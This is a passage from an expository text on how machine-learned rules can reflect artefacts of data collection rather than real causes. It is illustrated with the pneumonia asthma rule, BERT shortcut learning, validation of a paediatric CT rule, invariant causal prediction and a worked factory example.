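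The trouble is that the records and the doctors' decision concern two different probabilities:

in the records: Prob[death | asthma, usual hospital care]

for the decision: Prob[death | asthma, treatment at home]

In the invented figures, the first is 6 per cent and the second is presumably 15 per cent or more. The records have no data on the second, because every patient in them was in hospital. A model also can't estimate the effect of intensive care from them, because none of the 46 inputs describes treatment.

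The researchers knew that their data had this gap. Cooper and colleagues state that they assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They add that randomly assigning patients to hospital or home to test this would be unethical. The project's paper on the rule learner, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), makes the same assumption, which fails for asthma patients. The paper calls the two predicted groups "low risk" and "high risk" because the data could not show who would do well as an outpatient.

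Whether the asthma rule is an artefact depends on what it is used for. It is a reflective rule of the weaker grade when used to forecast deaths among hospital patients whose care stays the same, since it predicts correctly across many hospitals. But it is an artefact when used to decide whom to send home, because the records cover only patients whom hospitals admitted and treated.

Resampling may settle only part of the question. In Caruana and colleagues' newer model, the predicted risk of death jumps at about age 86. They suggest that the jump may be a flaw in the model, or that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. If it did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the data still couldn't show whether the patients' age or their doctors' behaviour caused the jump.

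### How artefacts get into the records

Artefact rules can arise in several ways, and more than one can affect the same data set.

The asthma rule arose because people had already acted on the danger. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation for two other patterns in their model, where chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appear to lower the risk of death. At the factory, mechanics might service every machine with an oil leak before it can fail. A learner could then return the rule IF oil leak THEN no failure, and a manager who relied on it might cancel the servicing.

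In other cases, an input contains the outcome or someone's judgement of it, a problem called leakage. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks would be missing in normal use, when the network is supposed to help make that judgement. The factory's inspection tag is another example, since it records an inspector's suspicion. Timing can cause a milder form of leakage. The pneumonia records gave the most abnormal findings from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so some inputs may date from after the admission decision the models were meant to support.

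The selection of cases can also create a misleading link. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on the records of 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. Newborn babies had a lower predicted risk than other patients. They suggest this is partly because hospitals don't discharge newborns who are at risk. A rule such as IF newborn THEN unlikely to return would therefore partly describe how doctors decide whether to discharge a newborn.

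Conventions for labelling outcomes are another possible source. In the pneumonia data, "alive" included patients who had moved to another hospital, whatever happened to them there. If hospitals transferred many of their sickest patients, a learner could link signs of severe illness to survival. Cooper and colleagues report no such rule, but the way inputs were recorded did affect what a model learned. The database stored a zero both for a normal measurement and for one that the medical record didn't mention. In the newer model, patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, had a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy, so a missing result predicts survival without causing it.

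Finally, a feature can accompany the outcome in the training cases without causing it, as the jungle does in photographs of tigers. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on such a feature instead of the pattern its designers intended.

### A hundred runs of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". A model can get many such pairs right by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

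They started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and trained it on this task 100 times. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer changed between runs. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same answer for 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs.

A second test contained pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on the five types of pair whose second sentence rearranges words from the first.

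| Type of sentence pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Over all five types, the runs scored between 5 and 55 per cent. On similar pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, they scored between 93 and 98 per cent. The models were therefore not guessing, which would score about 50 per cent on both sets. A model that used only the shortcut would score zero on the first set and 100 per cent on the second, so the runs combined the shortcut with some sensitivity to grammar, in proportions that the usual test did not reveal.

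Later research divided the same 100 models into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group was relatively successful and used grammar, while the other largely ignored word order. Even the best run, however, got almost half of the misleading pairs wrong. The two groups also lie in separate low-error regions of the possible weights, so the random choices in a run help determine which region training ends in.

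Every run shared a shortcut on the passive sentences. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", the models almost always accepted that the senators had helped the managers. An analyst comparing the runs would notice that they disagree about swapped subjects and objects and would look more closely, but on passives would find that they agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer.

The experiment can't show where that agreement comes from, because all 100 runs used the same training data and started from the same version of BERT, and either could have caused it. McCoy and colleagues expect that the runs would differ even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training.

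BERT dates from 2018, and far larger models trained on far more text have since replaced it, so the percentages don't estimate how often current models take this shortcut. But however large the model is, the usual test still can't distinguish two rules that give the same answers.

### Artefacts of every run and artefacts of some

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They examine how differently these models, which form a Rashomon set, behave on data from other sources.

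Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

so the early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 1.2 and D = 1, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the first about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues show that the value of D at which the fitting starts determines which forecast comes out.

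Genetic prediction can involve a choice like the one between heat and fan in the factory example. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the correlated groups. The models did about equally well on British test data. On data from people outside the British group, their results varied far more, and a model's rank in one population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

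They contrast this with *structural* failures, in which the most accurate model for the training population has to use the misleading link. The surgical ink is one of their examples, and the asthma rule and the tag rule also fit. A model that ignored asthma would predict deaths in the hospital records slightly less accurately, so training pushes every run toward the rule. When a procedure is underspecified, the good rule and the bad one are equally accurate, so some runs may learn the good rule and others the bad one.

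All runs would be expected to share a structural failure, but they can also share one that isn't structural, as the passive sentences show. No run learned to handle passives correctly, although a model that did would lose nothing on the usual test and might even gain, since the 526 pairs that all 100 models got wrong include some with many shared words but no implication. A defect common to all runs can therefore come from the learner or its starting point as well as from the data.

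Comparing runs can therefore reveal artefacts that only some of them have learned, but not those that all of them share.

### True to the model or true to the data?

An artefact rule can still accurately describe a model. If a network has learned that asthma lowers risk, an extraction method that left this rule out because it is medically wrong would have lower fidelity and would hide a danger. Finding the rule is useful to someone auditing the network, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about asthma.

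The pneumonia project benefited from the rule in the first way. On one data set, the neural networks rated a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. It could have corrected the asthma problem, but nobody could read the networks to see what else they had learned. For example, they might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women survived more often because they received more care.

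Researchers draw a similar distinction when they debate whether explanations that score the importance of inputs should be true to the model or true to the data. Suppose the factory's network uses heat and ignores the fan. Half of the overloaded machines with sound bearings are hot, and the fan runs at full speed on exactly those.

A method that is true to the model changes only the fan setting. The network's prediction stays the same, so the fan gets no credit. A method that is true to the data measures how much the fan setting reveals about the prediction. Among these machines, knowing that the fan is at full speed raises the chance that the network predicts failure from 50 to 100 per cent, so the fan gets credit even though the network never uses it.

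Each approach has a drawback. A method that gives credit to unused inputs would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses applicants' sex. But changing one input alone creates cases that may never occur, such as a hot machine with a stopped fan, and nobody has checked the network's answers to them against real outcomes. Someone studying the machines may also want to know that the fan carries information about failures, whether or not this network uses it.

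The asthma rule is true of both the model and the records. Changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record lowers the risk that logistic regression predicts, and patients with asthma die less often in the records. But the rule is wrong about what would happen if doctors sent those patients home. Caruana and colleagues therefore warn against reading their model causally, even though anyone can see exactly how it makes its predictions.

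The rule was also only indirect evidence of what the neural networks had learned. A separate rule learner had found it in the data, and the team inferred, without extracting it from a network, that the more accurate networks must have learned the same pattern. That inference is reasonable for a strong pattern that logistic regression also picked up, but equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, as the loan-default comparison showed.

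The rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The newer model showed that both had misleading links to survival, much like asthma. Caruana believes the neural networks of the 1990s had learned these links too, although the asthma rule was the only visible sign of trouble at the time.

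## Which tests separate rules about the world from artefacts?

Checks that use only the original records cannot expose an artefact that every run shares. An analyst needs evidence from outside those records, such as cases from another place or the results of deliberately changing the rule's condition.

### A children's injury rule at new hospitals

The most direct test is to apply a rule, unchanged, to cases from another place or a later period. Medical researchers call this external validation, and they have done it several times for a rule about injured children.

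A few children who suffer a blow to the abdomen have an internal injury that needs urgent treatment. A CT scan can find it, but the radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) therefore used the records of 12,044 children from 20 American emergency departments to derive a rule that a child with none of seven warning signs has a very low risk of such an injury. *Management of Pediatric Solid Organ Injuries* lists the signs as injury to the abdominal wall (including a seat belt mark), reduced consciousness, abdominal tenderness, abdominal pain, injury to the chest wall, weak breath sounds and vomiting.

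Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, first examined the rule using only the original data. They followed the PCS (predictability, computability and stability) framework, which requires that a model predicts well, that others can feasibly rerun the analysis, and that the conclusions hold under other reasonable choices by the analyst. They trained several rule learners on two thirds of the children and tested them on the rest. The table shows sensitivity, the share of children with a serious injury whom a model identifies.

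| Model | Training part | Held-out part |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 98% | 94% |
| RuleFit | 95% | 97% |
| Rule list (CART) | 94% | 91% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% |
| Decision tree (CART) | 95% | 84% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% |

The held-out data included only 70 seriously injured children, so each child counts for 1.4 percentage points. Even so, the forest's 27-point drop is far too large to be luck. Of the seven signs, injury to the abdominal wall, reduced consciousness and tenderness recurred most often across the models.

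Kornblith and colleagues applied the models to 2,188 children from 14 other trauma centres. The original rule identified 60 of the 62 seriously injured children, a sensitivity of 97 per cent. Its specificity, the share of children without such an injury who have none of the signs, was 44 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent in the original data. The models ranked in the same order as in the first stage, so that stage had predicted which would perform better on new patients. Kornblith and colleagues still write that PCS cannot replace external validation. Their validation data had gaps, because the centres had not enrolled every eligible child and had followed the children up only through medical records.

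In a later, larger test, *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024) enrolled 7,542 children at six emergency departments between 2016 and 2021, and recorded the warning signs before anyone saw the scan results. All 145 children with a serious injury had at least one sign. Another 3,488 children had no signs.

In the second result, 3,488 is the number of children without signs. About 7,400 children had no serious injury, so roughly 3,900 of them had at least one sign. *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary by NICHD, the American institute that funded the study, presents the result as if the rule had recognised every child without a serious injury. The absence of signs correctly ruled out a serious injury every time, but less than 4 per cent of the children with at least one sign had a serious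 injury.

After these tests, it is very unlikely that the rule is a coincidence or comes from a habit at the first 20 hospitals. But the tests don't show that the signs cause the injury. Tenderness, for example, results from an injury, and a painkiller that removes the tenderness leaves the injury in place. The rule is therefore reflective in the weaker grade, which is enough for deciding whom to scan.

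### When the new records have their own flaw

A new site can also introduce an artefact. Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, applied the rule to old records from a trauma centre in Hong Kong. Of the 458 children with complete data, 38 had at least one sign, including all 13 with a serious injury. Sensitivity was therefore 100 per cent, but with so few injuries the 95 per cent interval runs from 61 to 100.

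The reported specificity was 97.2 per cent, more than twice the American figure. Tsang and colleagues attribute much of this to the records. Doctors may not have written down a mild bruise or a brief bout of vomiting, and unrecorded signs counted as absent. The figure also leaves out 13 children who had a sign but no abdominal scan. Including them lowers it to 420 out of 445, or 94.4 per cent. The paper's list of the seven signs also omits tenderness and counts the seat belt mark separately, so the rule tested may have been slightly different. A Japanese validation that Tsang and colleagues cite found a specificity of 65.1 per cent.

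External validation exposes an artefact only if the new site lacks the practice that produced it. The factory's tag rule fails at the second factory but would pass at one with the same practices as the first, just as the asthma rule held across many hospitals. A test site that gathers its data differently is therefore more useful than one that is merely far away.

### Extreme cases from the same records

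Researchers who have no data from another source sometimes hold back their most unusual cases for testing. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) did this in *NeuroRule* with public data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained a small neural network on cases whose measurements lay in the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the data, then evolved rule sets to imitate the network. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs with the 80 per cent split. "Inside" means held-out cases from the middle range, and "outside" means cases with extreme values.

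| Data set | Network, inside | Rules, inside | Network, outside | Rules, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.759 | 0.909 |
| Heart disease | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.829 |
| Diabetes | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.692 | 0.700 |

Across the three data sets and three splits, the network was more accurate than the rules in eight of nine comparisons inside the range, and the rules were more accurate in seven of nine outside it. Some differences were below one percentage point.

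The results suggest that a rule set can generalise better than the network it came from. The shape of the rules alone may explain this. A rule such as "IF the measurement is above 10 THEN malignant" gives the same classification at 11 and at 50, while a network's output can keep changing where it had no training cases.

Kodavanti and colleagues go further and infer that the rules capture the underlying principles of the data. Their experiments can't establish that, because nobody knows the true rules for these diseases. The extreme cases also come from the same data sets as the rest, so a rule that is an artefact of data collection could hold for them too.

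In a second experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets. The average number of conditions in the breast cancer rule sets fell from 38.6 to 1.5, and accuracy outside the range rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.925. For diabetes, the average fell from 103 to 6, and accuracy barely changed. If rule sets of such different lengths do about equally well, high accuracy on extreme cases doesn't show which one is the right description.

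The rules also describe the network poorly outside its training range. For breast cancer, the rules' accuracy outside that range differs from the network's by 15 percentage points, so their predictions must differ in at least 15 per cent of the cases.

### Links that stay the same in every environment

With data from several places, an analyst can ask a sharper question than whether a rule still predicts well. If the inputs in a rule are the direct causes of the outcome, the outcome should depend on them in the same way everywhere, however common those causes are in each place. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a test. They call each place, period or experimental condition an environment, and assume that in every environment

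Y = g(X_S*, ε)

Here Y is the outcome, S* is the set of inputs that directly cause it, and X_S* stands for the values of those inputs. The function g is the same everywhere. The random noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the causes. The test has three steps:

1. List every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome depends on those inputs in the same way in all environments, and reject the set if it does not.
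3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining set.

If each test has a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting a set, the chance that the method reports any input that is not a direct cause is at most 5 per cent. The true set of direct causes, S*, remains with a probability of at least 95 per cent. When it does, an input outside S* can't belong to every remaining set, so the method can't report it. This argument depends only on the test of S*, so the method needs no correction for the number of sets tested.

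At the two factories described so far, the method would report nothing. One machine in ten fails at each, so the failure rate is the same in both places even when no inputs are considered. The empty set therefore remains, and it contains no inputs.

Suppose the company adds a third factory in a hot country, with heavier loads and older bearings, where three machines in ten fail. Given enough records, the method now rejects the empty set. Every remaining set contains load, bearing condition and at least one of heat and fan speed. The method therefore reports load and bearing condition, but neither heat nor fan speed, because each of those two is missing from at least one remaining set. A fourth factory where the fans always run at full speed would distinguish heat from fan speed. Many overloaded machines there would have a fast fan but a cool motor, and would keep running, so every set without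 heat would fail the test.

Peters and colleagues show that this method can never support a causal claim from a single environment, because the empty set always passes. More environments can only help, if two assumptions hold. First, the differences between environments must not act directly on the outcome. If one factory had sturdier motors, heat would do less damage there, and the test could reject the true set. Second, no hidden cause can disturb the link, such as a poor lubricant that only one factory uses. They argue that such violations usually lead the method to miss causes rather than report false ones, because the test tends to reject every set.

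In simulations with 100 settings, the method kept its error rate at or below 5 per cent, while every other method reached 40 per cent or more in some settings. Because it is cautious, it was the best at finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise to infer the direction of cause and effect.

With real data, the correct answer is usually unknown. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment on their paper, points out that analysts therefore can't easily tell from the data at hand whether to trust the output of such a method. The best check is to intervene in the system that produced the data.

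### Changing the condition by hand

An intervention changes a rule's condition, keeping everything else as constant as possible, to see whether the outcome changes. The factory could take 20 hot, overloaded machines with sound bearings, pick ten at random and cool them. If the heat rule is right, the ten left hot will fail and the ten cooled ones will keep running. A trial this small is enough when the effect is this strong, because if cooling had no effect and ten of the 20 were going to fail anyway, the chance that those ten were exactly the uncooled ones would be 1 in 184,756.

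The fan rule and the tag rule would not pass such a trial, because changing the fan speed or hanging up a tag does not affect whether a machine fails.

Peters and colleagues used interventions to check their method on yeast. They had activity measurements for 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. When the method proposed that gene A influences gene B, they looked at the strain without gene A, having kept that strain out of the analysis. They counted the link as correct if gene B's activity in that strain was among the highest or lowest 1 per cent of ordinary values. About 9.2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs pass this check.

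| Method | Correct among its top eight links |
|---|---|
| Invariance | 6 |
| Two other methods for finding causes | 2 each |
| Correlation, ordinary samples | 1 |
| Correlation, all samples | 2 |

Strong correlations therefore predicted the effect of a deletion little better than guessing did. The invariance method did far better, but eight links is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings. When Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted the data less well, only 9 of 21 links were correct.

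The method's third most significant link was one of the two failures. The relation between the genes had looked the same in ordinary and altered yeast, but deleting the supposed cause left the other gene as active as before. Peters and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a hidden cause and chance, since they had only one measurement per deletion. A deletion can also disturb other parts of the cell, so even an intervention may change more than the condition being tested.

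Testing a rule with two conditions requires a trial of each condition, and sometimes of both together. Peters and colleagues kept only links with a single cause, because testing joint causes could require deleting several genes at once. Some trials would be unacceptable, such as sending pneumonia patients home at random to test the asthma rule.

When researchers can't intervene, they can sometimes use a natural experiment. Peters and colleagues used the distance to the nearest four-year college to divide 4,739 American school pupils into two environments, those within ten miles and those farther away. They looked for causes of earning a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of inputs, 1,565 passed the test. The method returned two causes: the pupil's score on an achievement test and whether the father had a college degree.

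This result is harder to trust than the yeast links. Peters and colleagues assume that distance has no direct influence on who earns a degree, although a nearby college could make studying cheaper. If the assumption is wrong, they expect the method to miss causes rather than add false ones, but they acknowledge that the truth is hard to verify here.

### Removing an input or planting a meaningless one

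When an intervention is impossible, an analyst can still change the data. The simplest way is to remove a suspect input, retrain the model and compare the results. At the factory, this test shows that the tag is unnecessary for prediction. Removing it raises accuracy on the original records from 99 to 100 per cent, because the ten false alarms disappear and the heat and bearing rules catch every failure without it.

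Removing an input is less informative when another input can take its place. Without heat, the program returns the fan rule and accuracy stays the same, even though heat is a real cause. An artefact can also persist this way. If the pneumonia records had listed asthma medication, a model without the asthma column could have learned the same misleading pattern from the medication.

The children's injury rule shows how much a test's result can depend on where the test is done. Kornblith and colleagues compared all seven signs with only the three that had recurred most often. At the 14 new centres, the three signs identified the same 60 of 62 seriously injured children as the full rule, so the other four appeared to add nothing. In the original data, the full rule identified 197 of 203 such children, while the three signs identified 186. Kornblith and colleagues consider missing those 11 additional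 children unacceptable.

If those 11 children had been spread randomly among the 265 seriously injured children in the two data sets, the chance that none came from the new centres would be about 5 per cent. So luck could explain this, but the centres may also have seen different kinds of injury. Either way, 62 injured children are too few to justify dropping the four signs.

Shuffling an input's values after training, as in the loan-default comparison, shows only how much the existing model relies on that input. Kornblith and colleagues used this measure, called permutation importance, to help identify the stable signs. At the factory, shuffling the tags among the machines would raise errors in run 1 from 10 to about 45, because most of the 50 tags would go to sound machines. The tag would seem important, although training without it gives a better model.

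An analyst can also add an input known to be meaningless and see whether the learner uses it. The factory could add a coin flip for each machine. If the program returns a rule such as IF blue casing AND heads THEN failure, its settings allow rules based on coincidence. A shuffled copy of a real column is a fairer test than a coin flip, because it has the same values in the same proportions and so gives the learner as many chances to find a coincidence. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's vitamin experiment used such shuffled columns.

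A learner that ignores planted inputs is unlikely to build many rules on pure noise. But this test doesn't apply to the tag or the fan, because both are linked to failure.

### Asking people who know the subject

Experts can recognise artefacts because they know things the records leave out, such as why a machine has a tag. They usually read each rule and judge whether it makes sense. For *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), Pazzani and colleagues ran a rule learner on two data sets, one on screening for dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability, with and without "monotonicity constraints". These constraints fix the direction of a link in advance, so that, for example, a worse memory test score can never lower the predicted risk of dementia.

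The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The paper concludes that agreement with existing medical knowledge is one reason experts accept a rule.

Checking rules against existing knowledge can expose artefacts that contradict it, but not those that agree with it. Doctors could spot the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and a constraint that asthma can never lower the risk of death would have blocked it. But an engineer would probably accept the tag rule at once, even though it is an artefact, because machines with a warning tag are expected to fail more often. The check can also make a true rule look like an artefact if the rule contradicts current knowledge.

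Expert approval can also become a goal in itself. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, argue that physicians will probably need to understand and trust the output of such models. A convincing explanation may win that trust even if it is wrong. To measure how often this happens, an analyst could mix rules known to be false into the list and count how many the experts approve. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice* describes a similar test, in which a team gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians advice on chest X-rays, some of it deliberately inaccurate.

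It helps to ask experts how each value got into the records, as well as whether the rule sounds right. In a similar step before Kornblith and colleagues' external test, the leaders of both original studies checked that each warning sign meant the same thing in the two data sets. At the factory, asking who hangs the tags and when would expose the tag rule without any new data.

### The factory's five rules under five tests

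The results in the table are predicted from the setup of the factory example, not measured. The program has enough time to try every combination, and it accepts rules that cover at least five machines with a confidence of at least 60 per cent. For reseeding and resampling, the heat and fan rules count as one group, because each run keeps only one of them. The significance test uses the Bonferroni limit for 9,920 candidates. The new site is the second factory, where the fans work as they do at the first.

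Resampling and the significance test remove the Monday rule. The tag rule passes both and fails only at the new site, where every machine has a tag. The fan rule also passes at the new site, but it fails under the intervention. If the new site's fans always ran at full speed, the fan rule would fail there instead.

| Conditions for failure | Reseeding | Resampling | Corrected significance test | New site | Intervention |
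|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot AND overloaded | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| worn bearing | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| fan at full speed AND overloaded | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| inspection tag | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| built on Monday AND blue casing | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
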